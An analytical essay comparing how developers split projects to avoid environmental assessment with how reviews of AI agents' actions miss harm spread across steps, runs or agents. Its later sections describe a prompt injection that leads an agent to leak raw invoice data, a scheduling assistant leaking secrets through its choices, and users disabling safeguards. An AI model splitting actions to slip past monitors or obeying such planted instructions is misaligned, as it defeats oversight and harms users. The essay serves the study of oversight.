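| Area | Work on Madrid's ring road became 15 subprojects, each below the threshold |
| Time | Dutch rules allowed a developer to build fewer than ten wind turbines without an assessment, then apply to add more |
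| Owner | Two companies with the same address applied to build adjacent solar farms in England |
| Legal procedure | A Spanish wind farm became two projects, one for the turbines and one for the electrical equipment |

Builders often split projects for innocent reasons, because the money arrives in stages or because nobody yet knows whether a second stage will be worthwhile. One Spanish court accepted the division of a motorway project because it was based on budgets and priorities. In a case about an electrical substation, Spain's Supreme Court said the main question was whether a division looked artificial or followed from gradual planning. An AI agent also has an innocent reason to divide its work, since it can make only one tool call at a time.

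Shrinking a project is different from splitting it. The Danish farmers who applied for 249 animal units, one below the limit, may have wanted only to avoid a full assessment. But a farm that stays at 249 units pollutes a little less than a larger one would have. If the farmer's brother then opens another farm of 249 units next door, the two farms have 498 units between them, and neither gets a full assessment. The first application doesn't show which case it is unless the screener knows what else the family plans to build.

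### How common is splitting?

There is no reliable count of how many projects are split. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. The review focuses on Spain and draws on literature, legislation, court cases and practice. These sources can show that splitting takes many forms, but not what share of projects it affects.

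Ghirxi reproduces Enríquez de Salamanca's list of court decisions on project splitting, five from the EU Court of Justice and 19 from Spanish courts. Twelve of the Spanish decisions concerned wind farms. In roughly half of the Spanish cases, the court found nothing wrong with the division. The list leaves out any split that nobody noticed or could afford to challenge.

A European Commission survey in 2009 found that most member states had recorded cases of splitting, including pig farms in Romania and ski lifts in Bulgaria. Malta reported none, but Ghirxi later found several alleged cases there. In one, residents argued that a housing development of more than 30,000 square metres should have had an assessment, but the appeal tribunal did not agree.

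Another way to look for avoidance is to count the projects that fall just below a threshold. This method doesn't depend on complaints, and a large cluster there is hard to explain by chance. But a cluster doesn't show whether developers split their projects or shrank them.

### Indian mines under five hectares

An Indian rule from 2006 exempted mining leases of less than five hectares from environmental clearance, the national approval that follows screening and any assessment. In June 2011 the state of Haryana announced an auction of quarries for boulders, gravel and sand. According to a court ruling on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, no quarry was to exceed 4.5 hectares.

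The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Deepak Kumar v. State of Haryana*. According to the judgment published by IELRC, an environmental law research centre, the Court told an expert committee to find out whether someone had tried to get around the rule by splitting one continuous area into pieces. The committee reported that leases this small needed no clearance. It also looked at neighbouring states and found four lots under five hectares in one district of Uttar Pradesh where the state had allowed mining without clearance, according to the extract on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

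In February 2012 the Court ordered states to grant or renew these small leases only after the national environment ministry had cleared them. The order covered every small lease for sand, gravel and similar minerals, so nobody had to prove that a state had split a particular site on purpose. The InforMEA summary also records the Court's concern about sand mining in and beside rivers, where many small pits can damage the same stretch of water.

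In this case, the government that drew the boundaries was also selling the leases. A public authority can have as much reason as a private company to keep a project below a threshold.

The ruling closed the legal gap, but it did not stop unapproved mining. In a 2025 report on one state, India's national auditor, the CAG, still listed minerals that operators had removed from leases under five hectares without clearance.

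### English solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

The clearest figures on clustering come from a threshold that decides who approves a project, not whether it needs an environmental assessment. Until the end of 2025, solar farms in England above 50 megawatts needed consent from a government minister under a system for nationally significant infrastructure, while smaller ones went to the local council. Screening for environmental assessment is a separate step, and in March 2026 a council decided that a proposed 99.9-megawatt farm did not need an assessment.

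Getting consent through the national process typically takes three to four and a half years, according to Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), an article by two consultancies. A council that approves a farm at the first attempt typically takes 12 to 18 months.

Developers responded by keeping solar farms just under the 50-megawatt threshold. Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024) reports 174 solar farms, built or planned, at 49.9 megawatts and no proposals between 50 and 99.9. Analysts at the property firm Savills, writing in IPE Real Assets, counted 1,844 solar projects, excluding Scotland, that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024. Only 12 were above 50 megawatts, and the smallest of those was 138. Developers who had to go through the national process evidently chose projects large enough to justify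 the expense.

Developers probably shrank most of these solar farms rather than splitting them. Frankham X Alpaca Communications describe a developer with an offer to connect 75 megawatts to the grid, who could either go through the national process or build only 50 megawatts and leave a third of the connection unused. A smaller farm takes up less land, but a country then needs more farms to produce the same amount of solar power.

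The capacity figure is also a poor guide to the size of the site, because the rule counts the power a farm can deliver, not the number of panels. Local Government Lawyer's *Clarity on solar overplanting* describes a scheme with enough panels to generate 78.54 megawatts but an output limited to 49.9. Developers have good engineering reasons to install extra panels, since panels often produce less than their maximum. But a neighbour worried about the view would care more about the number of panels than the output.

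The government raised the solar threshold to 100 megawatts on 31 December 2025, as Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026) reports. It had originally suggested 150 megawatts. In a Commons debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister said that a 100-megawatt threshold would let councils decide larger projects while limiting the number that go through the national process.

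Six months after the change, Frankham X Alpaca Communications listed seven early projects in the newly opened range, with capacities of 55, 60, 98, 98, 99.9, 99.9 and 100 megawatts. The first two suggest that the old gap has begun to fill, but the other five are within two megawatts of the new limit. Seven projects are far too few to measure the effect, and at least two of them started in the national process. Still, the cluster may have moved to the new limit. The government expected that it might. In the Lords debate, also on Parallel Parliament, one peer noted that the official impact assessment included plans to check for clustering below the new threshold.

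### When European courts treat two projects as one

The main EU case on splitting is *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), from 1999. Ireland had used size thresholds to decide which forestry and peat-extraction projects needed an assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that a country that sets thresholds must make sure developers can't avoid the law by splitting projects. Countries must also consider the combined effect of many small projects, because otherwise a whole type of development could escape assessment.

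The Court has applied this to projects divided in several ways. In 2008 it ruled on Madrid's 15 subprojects, which had to go through a further assessment. In 2009 it considered a power line with 7.4 kilometres in Austria and about 41 in Italy. Austria required an assessment only for lines of 15 kilometres or more, but the Court held that it had to assess the project even though its own part was shorter.

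Under these rulings, splitting a project doesn't remove the duty to assess it, but national courts still have to decide what counts as one project. Spanish courts have often looked at shared equipment. One court treated several groups of turbines as a single wind farm because they all used the same transformer station. Other courts accepted neighbouring wind farms as separate because each had its own access road and power line. But a developer could pass this test by building a second road, which would do more damage than sharing one.

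Even if two projects remain separate, the authorities may have to consider their combined effects. Spain's Supreme Court took this approach to several wind farms in 2013. *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) examines a more recent EU case about oil and gas exploration off the Italian region of Puglia. Italian law limited each permit to 750 square kilometres, and one company applied for four adjacent permits just below that size. The Court of Justice allowed a company to hold several such permits, as long as the authorities assessed their effects together.

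In the UK, courts ask whether a proposal is an integral part of a larger development that will inevitably follow. Brodies, a law firm, gives the example of a bridge over a railway at Ashchurch. The bridge had no road at either end, and its only purpose was to open up land for housing. The planning authority and the High Court treated it as a separate project, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Brodies calls this a rare finding of splitting. In another case, a court decided that a sewage pumping station was not part of a large housing development because it would serve other homes too.

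In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), the High Court listed four factors for deciding whether developments are a single project: whether the sites have the same owner or promoter, whether the authority is deciding on them at the same time, whether one part could function without the other, and whether each would go ahead on its own. No single factor is decisive. Two developments may exceed a threshold only when counted as one, so the answer can determine whether they are assessed at all. According to Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one*, considering the combined effects of two separate projects is generally narrower than assessing them as a single project.

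The solar threshold raised a similar question under a different law. In 2022 a council in Nottinghamshire received applications for two adjacent solar farms of 49.9 megawatts each. The applicants were different companies, but they shared an address, an agent and a landowner. The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) suggested checking whether the farms would share a grid connection, a contractor or an operator. It also noted that people would probably see them as one solar park. But the Inspectorate had no power to decide whether the farms counted as one project, and it knew of no court decision that had settled the question.

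A court has since ruled on a 32-megawatt solar farm planned next to an existing one of 50 megawatts. According to TLT's *Adjacent solar developments ruled not to be a single NSIP*, the judge decided that the most important question was whether the two farms depended on each other to generate electricity. They did not, so they were separate, even though they were on the same owner's land. TLT, a law firm, advises developers who want to avoid the national process to make sure that adjoining farms can operate independently. That is a fair reading of the ruling, and it shows how developers can use a test for detecting splitting to plan a split.

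### The American tests after 2025

American courts ask whether two projects are *connected actions*. The best-known case is *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985). The US Forest Service had approved a logging road in Idaho after a short assessment of the road alone, and planned to assess the timber sales later. A federal appeals court required the agency to study the road and the sales together, because loggers couldn't reach the timber without the road and the agency wouldn't have built the road without the sales.

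The court relied on the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which treated actions as connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action. Agencies usually defend reviewing projects separately by arguing that each has *independent utility*, meaning it would be worth building even without the other.

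In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), another appeals court applied these ideas to a gas pipeline in the north-eastern US. The company had proposed four upgrades to the same line in quick succession, and the federal energy regulator had assessed one of them on its own. The court found that the upgrades were physically, functionally and financially linked and that their timing overlapped. It sent the case back for the regulator to consider them together.

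The Council weakened this protection in April 2025 when it withdrew its regulations, including the definition of connected actions. The National Environmental Policy Act does not define the term. Agencies can keep the test in their own procedures, but they no longer share a binding one.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The environmental impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but an appeals court had wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee them. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a study should go.

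The ruling did not overturn *Thomas* or *Delaware Riverkeeper*, and its facts were different. The railway's regulator had no authority over oil wells or refineries, whereas the Forest Service in *Thomas* controlled both the road and the timber sales. Courts were stopping highway departments from splitting road projects in the early 1970s, before the Council issued its regulations, so the principle doesn't depend entirely on those regulations.

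Still, challenging a split is now harder. A group may have no written definition to cite, and it has to persuade a judge who starts by deferring to the agency. A road built only to reach one timber sale would probably still fail the test. But an agency is now more likely to win a close case, such as one over a road that would also serve campers.

### Removing the threshold, counting neighbours or capping the total

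Enríquez de Salamanca recommends examining projects individually instead of using thresholds, which removes the limit that developers try to stay under. India did much the same for small mines. But individual examination takes a lot of work, as the roughly 900 Dutch examinations a year suggest. It also fails if the screener looks only at the project in the application, because two small quarries could each pass if nobody asked about the other.

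A second approach keeps the threshold but adds neighbouring projects together before applying it. Under a 2016 rule, India's environment ministry groups mining leases that are less than 500 metres apart in the same mineral area. Regulators don't have to prove intent or common ownership. However, a mine 510 metres away falls outside the group, so the distance becomes another threshold that developers can avoid. The rule may also be unfair to the last developer to arrive, who may need an assessment mainly because of what others have built.

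In American law, the section 390 exclusion for oil and gas covers disturbances of less than five acres each, but caps their total at 150 acres across a lease. A company could clear 30 patches of 4.9 acres each, or 147 acres in all. Clearing another 4.9 acres would exceed the cap, however the company divided the work.

The cap applies to each lease, so a company with two adjacent leases could disturb 300 acres. Like other size limits, it doesn't account for how sensitive the land is. Gaffigan also listed "individual surface disturbance" among the law's undefined terms, so local offices had to decide where one disturbance ended and the next began.

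Most of the other section 390 exclusions have no limit on the total. The one for developed fields, which accounted for more than 60% of the drilling permits approved under section 390, sets no maximum number of wells or acres. Its wording even encouraged splitting. It covered only a single well, so staff broke the law if they approved several wells in one document but could comply by approving the same wells in separate documents. Gaffigan listed piecemeal development among the concerns people had raised about the exclusions.

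Enríquez de Salamanca also recommends stronger *strategic environmental assessment*, which studies a whole plan or programme before anyone proposes individual projects. In a region that expects many wind farms, the assessment could set limits on their combined effects. Developers would then have less to gain from splitting a project, because the authorities would already have considered the projects together.

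## Should review cover the single action, the plan or the whole run?

A quarry company has to make a deliberate effort to split a project, but an AI agent splits every task into separate actions just by working on it. A run that does harm as a whole can therefore pass a check on each action, even if the agent never tried to avoid review.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only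 because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

### From one command to many agents

A reviewer could look at any of these units:

| Unit | Example | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Send report.csv to the auditor | Where the contents of the file came from |
| Chain of commands | Copy a file to a folder, then publish the folder | Anything the agent did before the chain |
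| Plan | A list of the files the agent intends to change | Later departures from the plan |
| Run | Everything the agent did on one task | Harm that builds up over several runs |
| Group of agents | Several agents that share a job | Agents that belong to someone else |

Claude Code's permission checker already reviews some commands together. Anthropic instructs it to treat commands joined on one line to run in sequence as a single action. The checker also judges scripts by what they will do, so it considers more than a single command. It still decides on one action at a time, but with most of the run so far as context.

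Claude Code's main agent can also hand part of a task to a helper agent. The checker reviews that part before the helper starts, while it can still be checked against what the user asked for. Once the helper is running, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request, so almost any task would look authorised.

When the helper finishes, the checker reviews all the helper's actions, in case something the helper read had misled it. If the checker finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad results, but it can't undo anything the helper has already done. The main protection against harmful actions by the helper is the ordinary check on each action.

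### What the earlier steps add

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two approaches. It contains 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but only one breaks the company's policy. In one pair, an agent fills out a review form for a marketing partner and submits it. The harmless version contains only overall statistics and approved details, while the other combines details that identify individual customers with their purchase histories.

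An AI model that judged only the last action caught 9% of the violations. The same model caught 96% when it also had the earlier steps and facts such as who had approved what, and it wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless versions. Four other models produced a similar gap.

Cong and colleagues chose cases in which no single step looked wrong, so the 9% partly reflects the test's design. It also isn't an estimate for Claude Code or Codex, whose checkers see earlier actions. But one rule-based guard that read the earlier steps without working out their combined effect still let through 92% of the violations. Claude Code's checker might also have trouble with the partner form, because it doesn't see the results of earlier commands and so might not know what the form contained.

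Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources an agent used to make each file. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps.

They also tested how much the earlier steps help people. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

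| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% |

For the invoices, the combined statement would explain that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The benefit of this last step is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The statement didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

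Even with the full history, AI models often misjudge long runs. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested models on 1,000 generated runs with an average of 49 tool calls each. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 62.7% correctly, and GLM-5.3, the most accurate, judged 83.4%. On a different test, with runs averaging fewer than two tool calls, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 94.9%.

These accuracy figures hide very different mistakes. About 60% of the long runs were safe, and the published scores imply roughly these error rates:

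| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38% | 3% |

GPT-6.1-Sol caught nearly every unsafe run but also flagged most of the safe ones. GLM-5.3 rarely flagged a safe run but missed more than a third of the unsafe ones.

A review of the finished run also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. It is better to decide before each consequential action whether it needs deeper review, using a record of the run so far.

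People can also check an agent's work at a few points during the run. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, because people could correct a mistake before the agent built on it, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The study did not measure harm, and an agent could still do something irreversible between two checks.

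### Reviewing a programme before its projects

In American environmental review, an agency can assess a policy, a plan or a group of related projects in a *programmatic review*. When someone proposes one of those projects, the agency can carry out a *tiered review*, which covers the particular site and relies on the programmatic review for the rest. (Here "tiered" means that one review builds on another, and is unrelated to the none, light and full tiers.) For example, an agency that expects ten solar farms in one desert could study their combined effect on wildlife once, then review each farm's own plot.

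Zapatka and Landau found that agencies rarely do this. In their September 2026 figures for low-carbon energy, power lines and utilities, only 161 of 1,326 environmental assessments and full impact statements, about 12%, were programmatic or tiered. They also compared how long the reviews took:

| Median days | Standard | Tiered | Programmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | 421 | 734 | Not given |
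| Full impact statement | 1,087 | 593 | 914 |

Tiered statements took much less time than standard ones, but tiered assessments took longer than standard assessments. Zapatka and Landau suggest that tiering saves time when a project can use a tiered assessment instead of a full statement. That would explain the pattern, but the figures don't show which projects would otherwise have needed a full statement.

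The times for tiered reviews also don't include the programmatic review they rely on. If the medians are typical, a programmatic statement takes 914 days and each tiered statement saves 494 days, so an agency would need at least two tiered statements to save time overall. This is a rough estimate because the samples are small and the times vary widely.

A user's approval of an agent's plan is similar to a programmatic review. The permission checker could then compare each action with the plan, and a typical session has enough actions to make reviewing the plan worthwhile even for a single task. As with the exclusion for the Macondo well, the weakness is that a mistake in the first review carries over to everything that relies on it.

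### Why users reject more plans than permissions

In the plan modes of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the agent reads the relevant files, then drafts a plan of its changes. The user can revise the plan before the agent starts making them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

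The gap could also arise without any extra attention, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject the whole plan over one of them. If a plan had 16 independent decisions and users objected to each 3% of the time, they would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

Rejecting a plan can also be milder than refusing a permission. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. The most common kind of plan was a single document that they refined by chatting with the agent, so sending it back was often an ordinary part of the work. The interviewees often skipped plans for small changes and asked for them mainly when a task was large, unfamiliar or sensitive, which gave them more to object to.

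The interviews don't suggest that people read plans especially carefully. Six of the ten interviewees skimmed them, limited their reading time or went through the review quickly, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later read the resulting code line by line. Felder and colleagues cite another company's system, in which engineers approved 82% of plans. A better test of attention would be to put a harmful step in some plans and count how many reviewers notice it.

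Presenting the plan differently may help. Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides the plan into parts, including the agent's assumptions, and lets the developer comment on each. In a trial with 16 developers, more of their comments were about how the software should behave and how to test it, but the review took longer.

An agent's actions need checking even after a careful review of its plan. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which the agents often departed from their plans.

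An approval can also go out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, the facts behind the approval had changed before the agent acted. For instance, a user might approve deleting an unused server, and a colleague might start using it before the agent deletes it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking, immediately before an action takes effect, that the approval covers that exact action and that the reasons for approving it still hold.

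### Limits on the total

Software can track some kinds of harm as they add up. Suppose a company lets its agent make payments under $50 without review. The agent could spend $1,470 in thirty payments of $49, and no reviewer would see any of them. A limit of $500 per run would prevent this. The first ten payments come to $490, so the software would block the eleventh or ask a person. Like the acreage cap on American oil and gas leases, the limit works however the agent divides up the spending.

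But an agent could still move the same $1,470 in three runs of ten payments each. To prevent that, the company would have to keep a total across runs, perhaps for each day or recipient. The limit also applies regardless of what the payments are for. It would let an agent send $490 to a fraudster but interrupt one issuing thirty legitimate refunds.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a language for writing limits that software tracks with a running count across an agent's calls. In one test, raising the limit on how often an agent could send a report left every existing task working but also let the agent send a second report. A company that checked only whether its tasks still worked after such a change would not notice the extra permission.

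Limiting the disclosure of information is harder, but sometimes possible. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a calendar assistant 60 times. In 22 runs, it disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. Comparing each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 runs. A guard that tracked the total and blocked anything over the agreed amount reduced it to zero, without blocking any of 120 harmless runs.

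That works if the designers can define in advance what to count, but often they can't, because the harm depends on which facts the agent reveals together. In the partner form, customers' names and a list of purchases might each be harmless alone, but together they expose what each person bought. A limit on the number of facts would treat that pair like any other, and would treat one password as less serious than a hundred published prices.

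Some disclosures don't show up even in the record of a whole run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers 10 o'clock if the busy time is an ordinary meeting, but 11 if it is a confidential interview and everything else is the same. Either offer is acceptable in itself, but the choice between them depends on the reason the assistant is supposed to keep private.

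Since each run on its own is consistent with the rules, a monitor that sees one run at a time can't catch this without also flagging runs that comply. Pandey and colleagues prove this mathematically. In their tests, nine AI models that checked the steps one by one almost never objected. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and the ninth did so in 17. A company could look for this kind of leak by giving its agent the same task twice and changing only the secret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials.

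Harm can also build up across agents. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found harmful conduct spread across hundreds of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the available controls depend on who runs the agents. An organisation that runs all of them can act on the whole system, but it loses that ability when its agents deal with other organisations' agents. A company could therefore keep one spending total for all its own agents, but it would need its suppliers' agreement to include their agents.

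## What does review cost, and what does overload do to reviewers?

A full environmental impact statement in the US typically takes years, while a user can approve an agent's action in seconds. Reviewers in both settings can receive more cases than they can handle. When environmental authorities are short of staff, they fall behind and applicants wait, whereas people who approve agent actions tend to keep up by reading less. In one large experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

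### Time and money by tier

US agencies usually finish a categorical exclusion in days or weeks. In 2023 Congress set time limits for the two deeper tiers. Zapatka and Landau measured how long these reviews had taken for low-carbon energy, power lines and utilities:

| Level of review | Legal limit | Median, all these projects | Median, solar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | 1 year | 10 months | 12 months |
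| Full impact statement | 2 years, or 3 if extraordinarily complex | 33 months | 21 months |

The typical assessment was already within the new limit, but the typical statement was well over it. Many of these reviews began before the limits existed, so the figures don't show whether agencies now comply. They are also approximate, because many documents lack a start or end date. The same researchers' comparison of standard and tiered reviews gave longer medians for standard reviews than the figures here, probably because it used a different set of reviews.

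European figures are patchier. The European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), a study by three consultancies, put the average for the whole process at 20.6 months, of which screening took 3.7. Only some countries could estimate the costs, and the consultancies also collected staff hours from individual cases:

| | Screening | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost, national estimates | €4,000–7,000 | €10,000–92,000 in most countries, €130,000–400,000 in Denmark |
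| Authority's staff time, individual cases | 20–248 hours | 45 to about 3,900 hours |

For large projects, the developer's cost is a small part of the budget. In the seven full assessments where developers gave a percentage, it was at most 0.5%. Some national estimates were much higher, and Estonia's reached 15%.

Screening in these cases took far longer than the hour or less that the UN manual suggests for most proposals. Officials usually had to consult other authorities, and sometimes the public. In three cases they asked the developer for more information, which added 65 to 77 days each time. Eight of the 13 screening decisions that the consultancies timed missed the national deadline.

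Even so, where developers could estimate how long screening had taken from start to finish, the official procedure usually accounted for only 17–26% of that time. Developers spent most of the rest collecting data and preparing documents.

### Page limits

The 2023 law also limited the main text of an environmental assessment to 75 pages. A full impact statement can run to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. Zapatka and Landau found that 83% of the energy-related assessments completed since then were within their limit. Of the full statements, 32% were within 150 pages, another 33% were within 300, and 35% were longer than 300.

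The 83% is weak evidence that the limit worked, because most assessments were already short enough and their length hardly changed. The median full statement did get shorter, from 260 pages to 212. However, agencies may have moved some of the text to appendices, which don't count towards the limit and which Zapatka and Landau did not measure. They also did not examine whether the shorter documents were worse.

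### Extra review as protection against lawsuits

An agency that fears a lawsuit may review a project more deeply than necessary. Oil and gas companies said this happened at offices that avoided the section 390 exclusions. The companies wanted more exclusions, so their complaint doesn't show how often it happened.

In offices that rarely used the exclusions, officials told the government's auditors that each one saved only a few hours of staff time, according to Gaffigan. Caution could therefore appeal to an official who was worried about a lawsuit, because the extra work would take little staff time.

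Officials in offices that used the exclusions often said that any one permit might not come through sooner, but that the office could probably process more permits in total. Reviewing one project more deeply than necessary may therefore make other applicants wait longer.

### Is review the main cause of delay?

Critics of the American law often blame it for slow construction. Zapatka and Landau cite earlier research that found other important causes, including finance, supply chains, local opposition, and agencies' staffing and coordination. They did not test which of these mattered most, and they say poor data has kept researchers from identifying which parts of the review cause delays.

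The claim is hard to defend for American energy projects in general, because most solar farms never need a federal review and agencies grant exclusions to most of the energy projects they do review. But a full environmental impact statement, at 33 months, takes long enough to affect a project's finances. The developer of a geothermal plant in Slovakia told the European consultancies that a long assessment had raised the project's cost by 30% because prices rose sharply during it.

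A shortage of staff can also slow a review. When the European Commission asked member states what delayed assessments, the most common answer, given by ten, was a lack of expertise, staff or resources. Eight mentioned missing or poor documents. These are the authorities' own explanations, and an authority may prefer to blame its budget or the applicant rather than its procedures.

If the staff shortage is real, shorter documents would help only a little when a file waits months for someone to open it. More staff would help, and so would better screening, since each unnecessary assessment takes time officials could spend on another project.

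### What people catch when they approve agent actions

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A better test is to show people a request they should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

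The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's permission checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the checker alone.

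Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on.

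Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the checker would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code, and programmers whose own files were at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the checker to catch, since checkers miss far more when the danger depends on an unstated limit. Anthropic did not report how often either the testers or the checker stopped harmless commands.

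Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those that used the checker. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it said that for anyone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the checker is "arguably a regression".

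The participants in Yan's study, who had no software background, did much better. Those who reviewed actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But they had only 18 requests to consider, written in plain language, and seven of those overreached. They spent about eight seconds on each request. A programmer who sees hundreds of harmless technical commands for each dangerous one has a much harder job.

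*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who use AI agents in software work, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

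More than three-quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they may be saving their attention for the requests that need it. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that this doesn't always work, though self-reported habits aren't directly comparable with an experiment on strangers' code.

### Does reviewers' care decline over months?

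The experiment covered single sessions. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from code review, where a programmer checks proposed changes before they become part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also left fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most on comments.

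Yu and colleagues checked other explanations. The changes did not get smaller over time. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, so they could not rule this out.

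The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If a growing workload was the cause, these reviewers were both falling behind, as environmental authorities do, and reading less carefully.

### How users escape the prompts

English developers avoided a slow approval process by building solar farms of 49.9 megawatts, just below the size that triggered it. Users of AI agents can turn the review off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used its bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Almost half of users had their own allow rules for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

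OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had written a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. Others switched to Full Access mode, which runs the agent without a sandbox to limit what it can do.

Some of this may reflect justified trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about Anthropic's February study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to run without review. But automatic approval removes the check on the rare task that turns out to be unsafe.

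*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make its effects clear. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it can't show how risky automatic approval is per session.

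The companies have mainly responded by asking people for approval less often. Under OpenAI's Auto-review, stops for human approval fell roughly 200-fold, which removes much of the reason to use a bypass and leaves few enough requests for people to read properly.

### What a false alarm does to the next review

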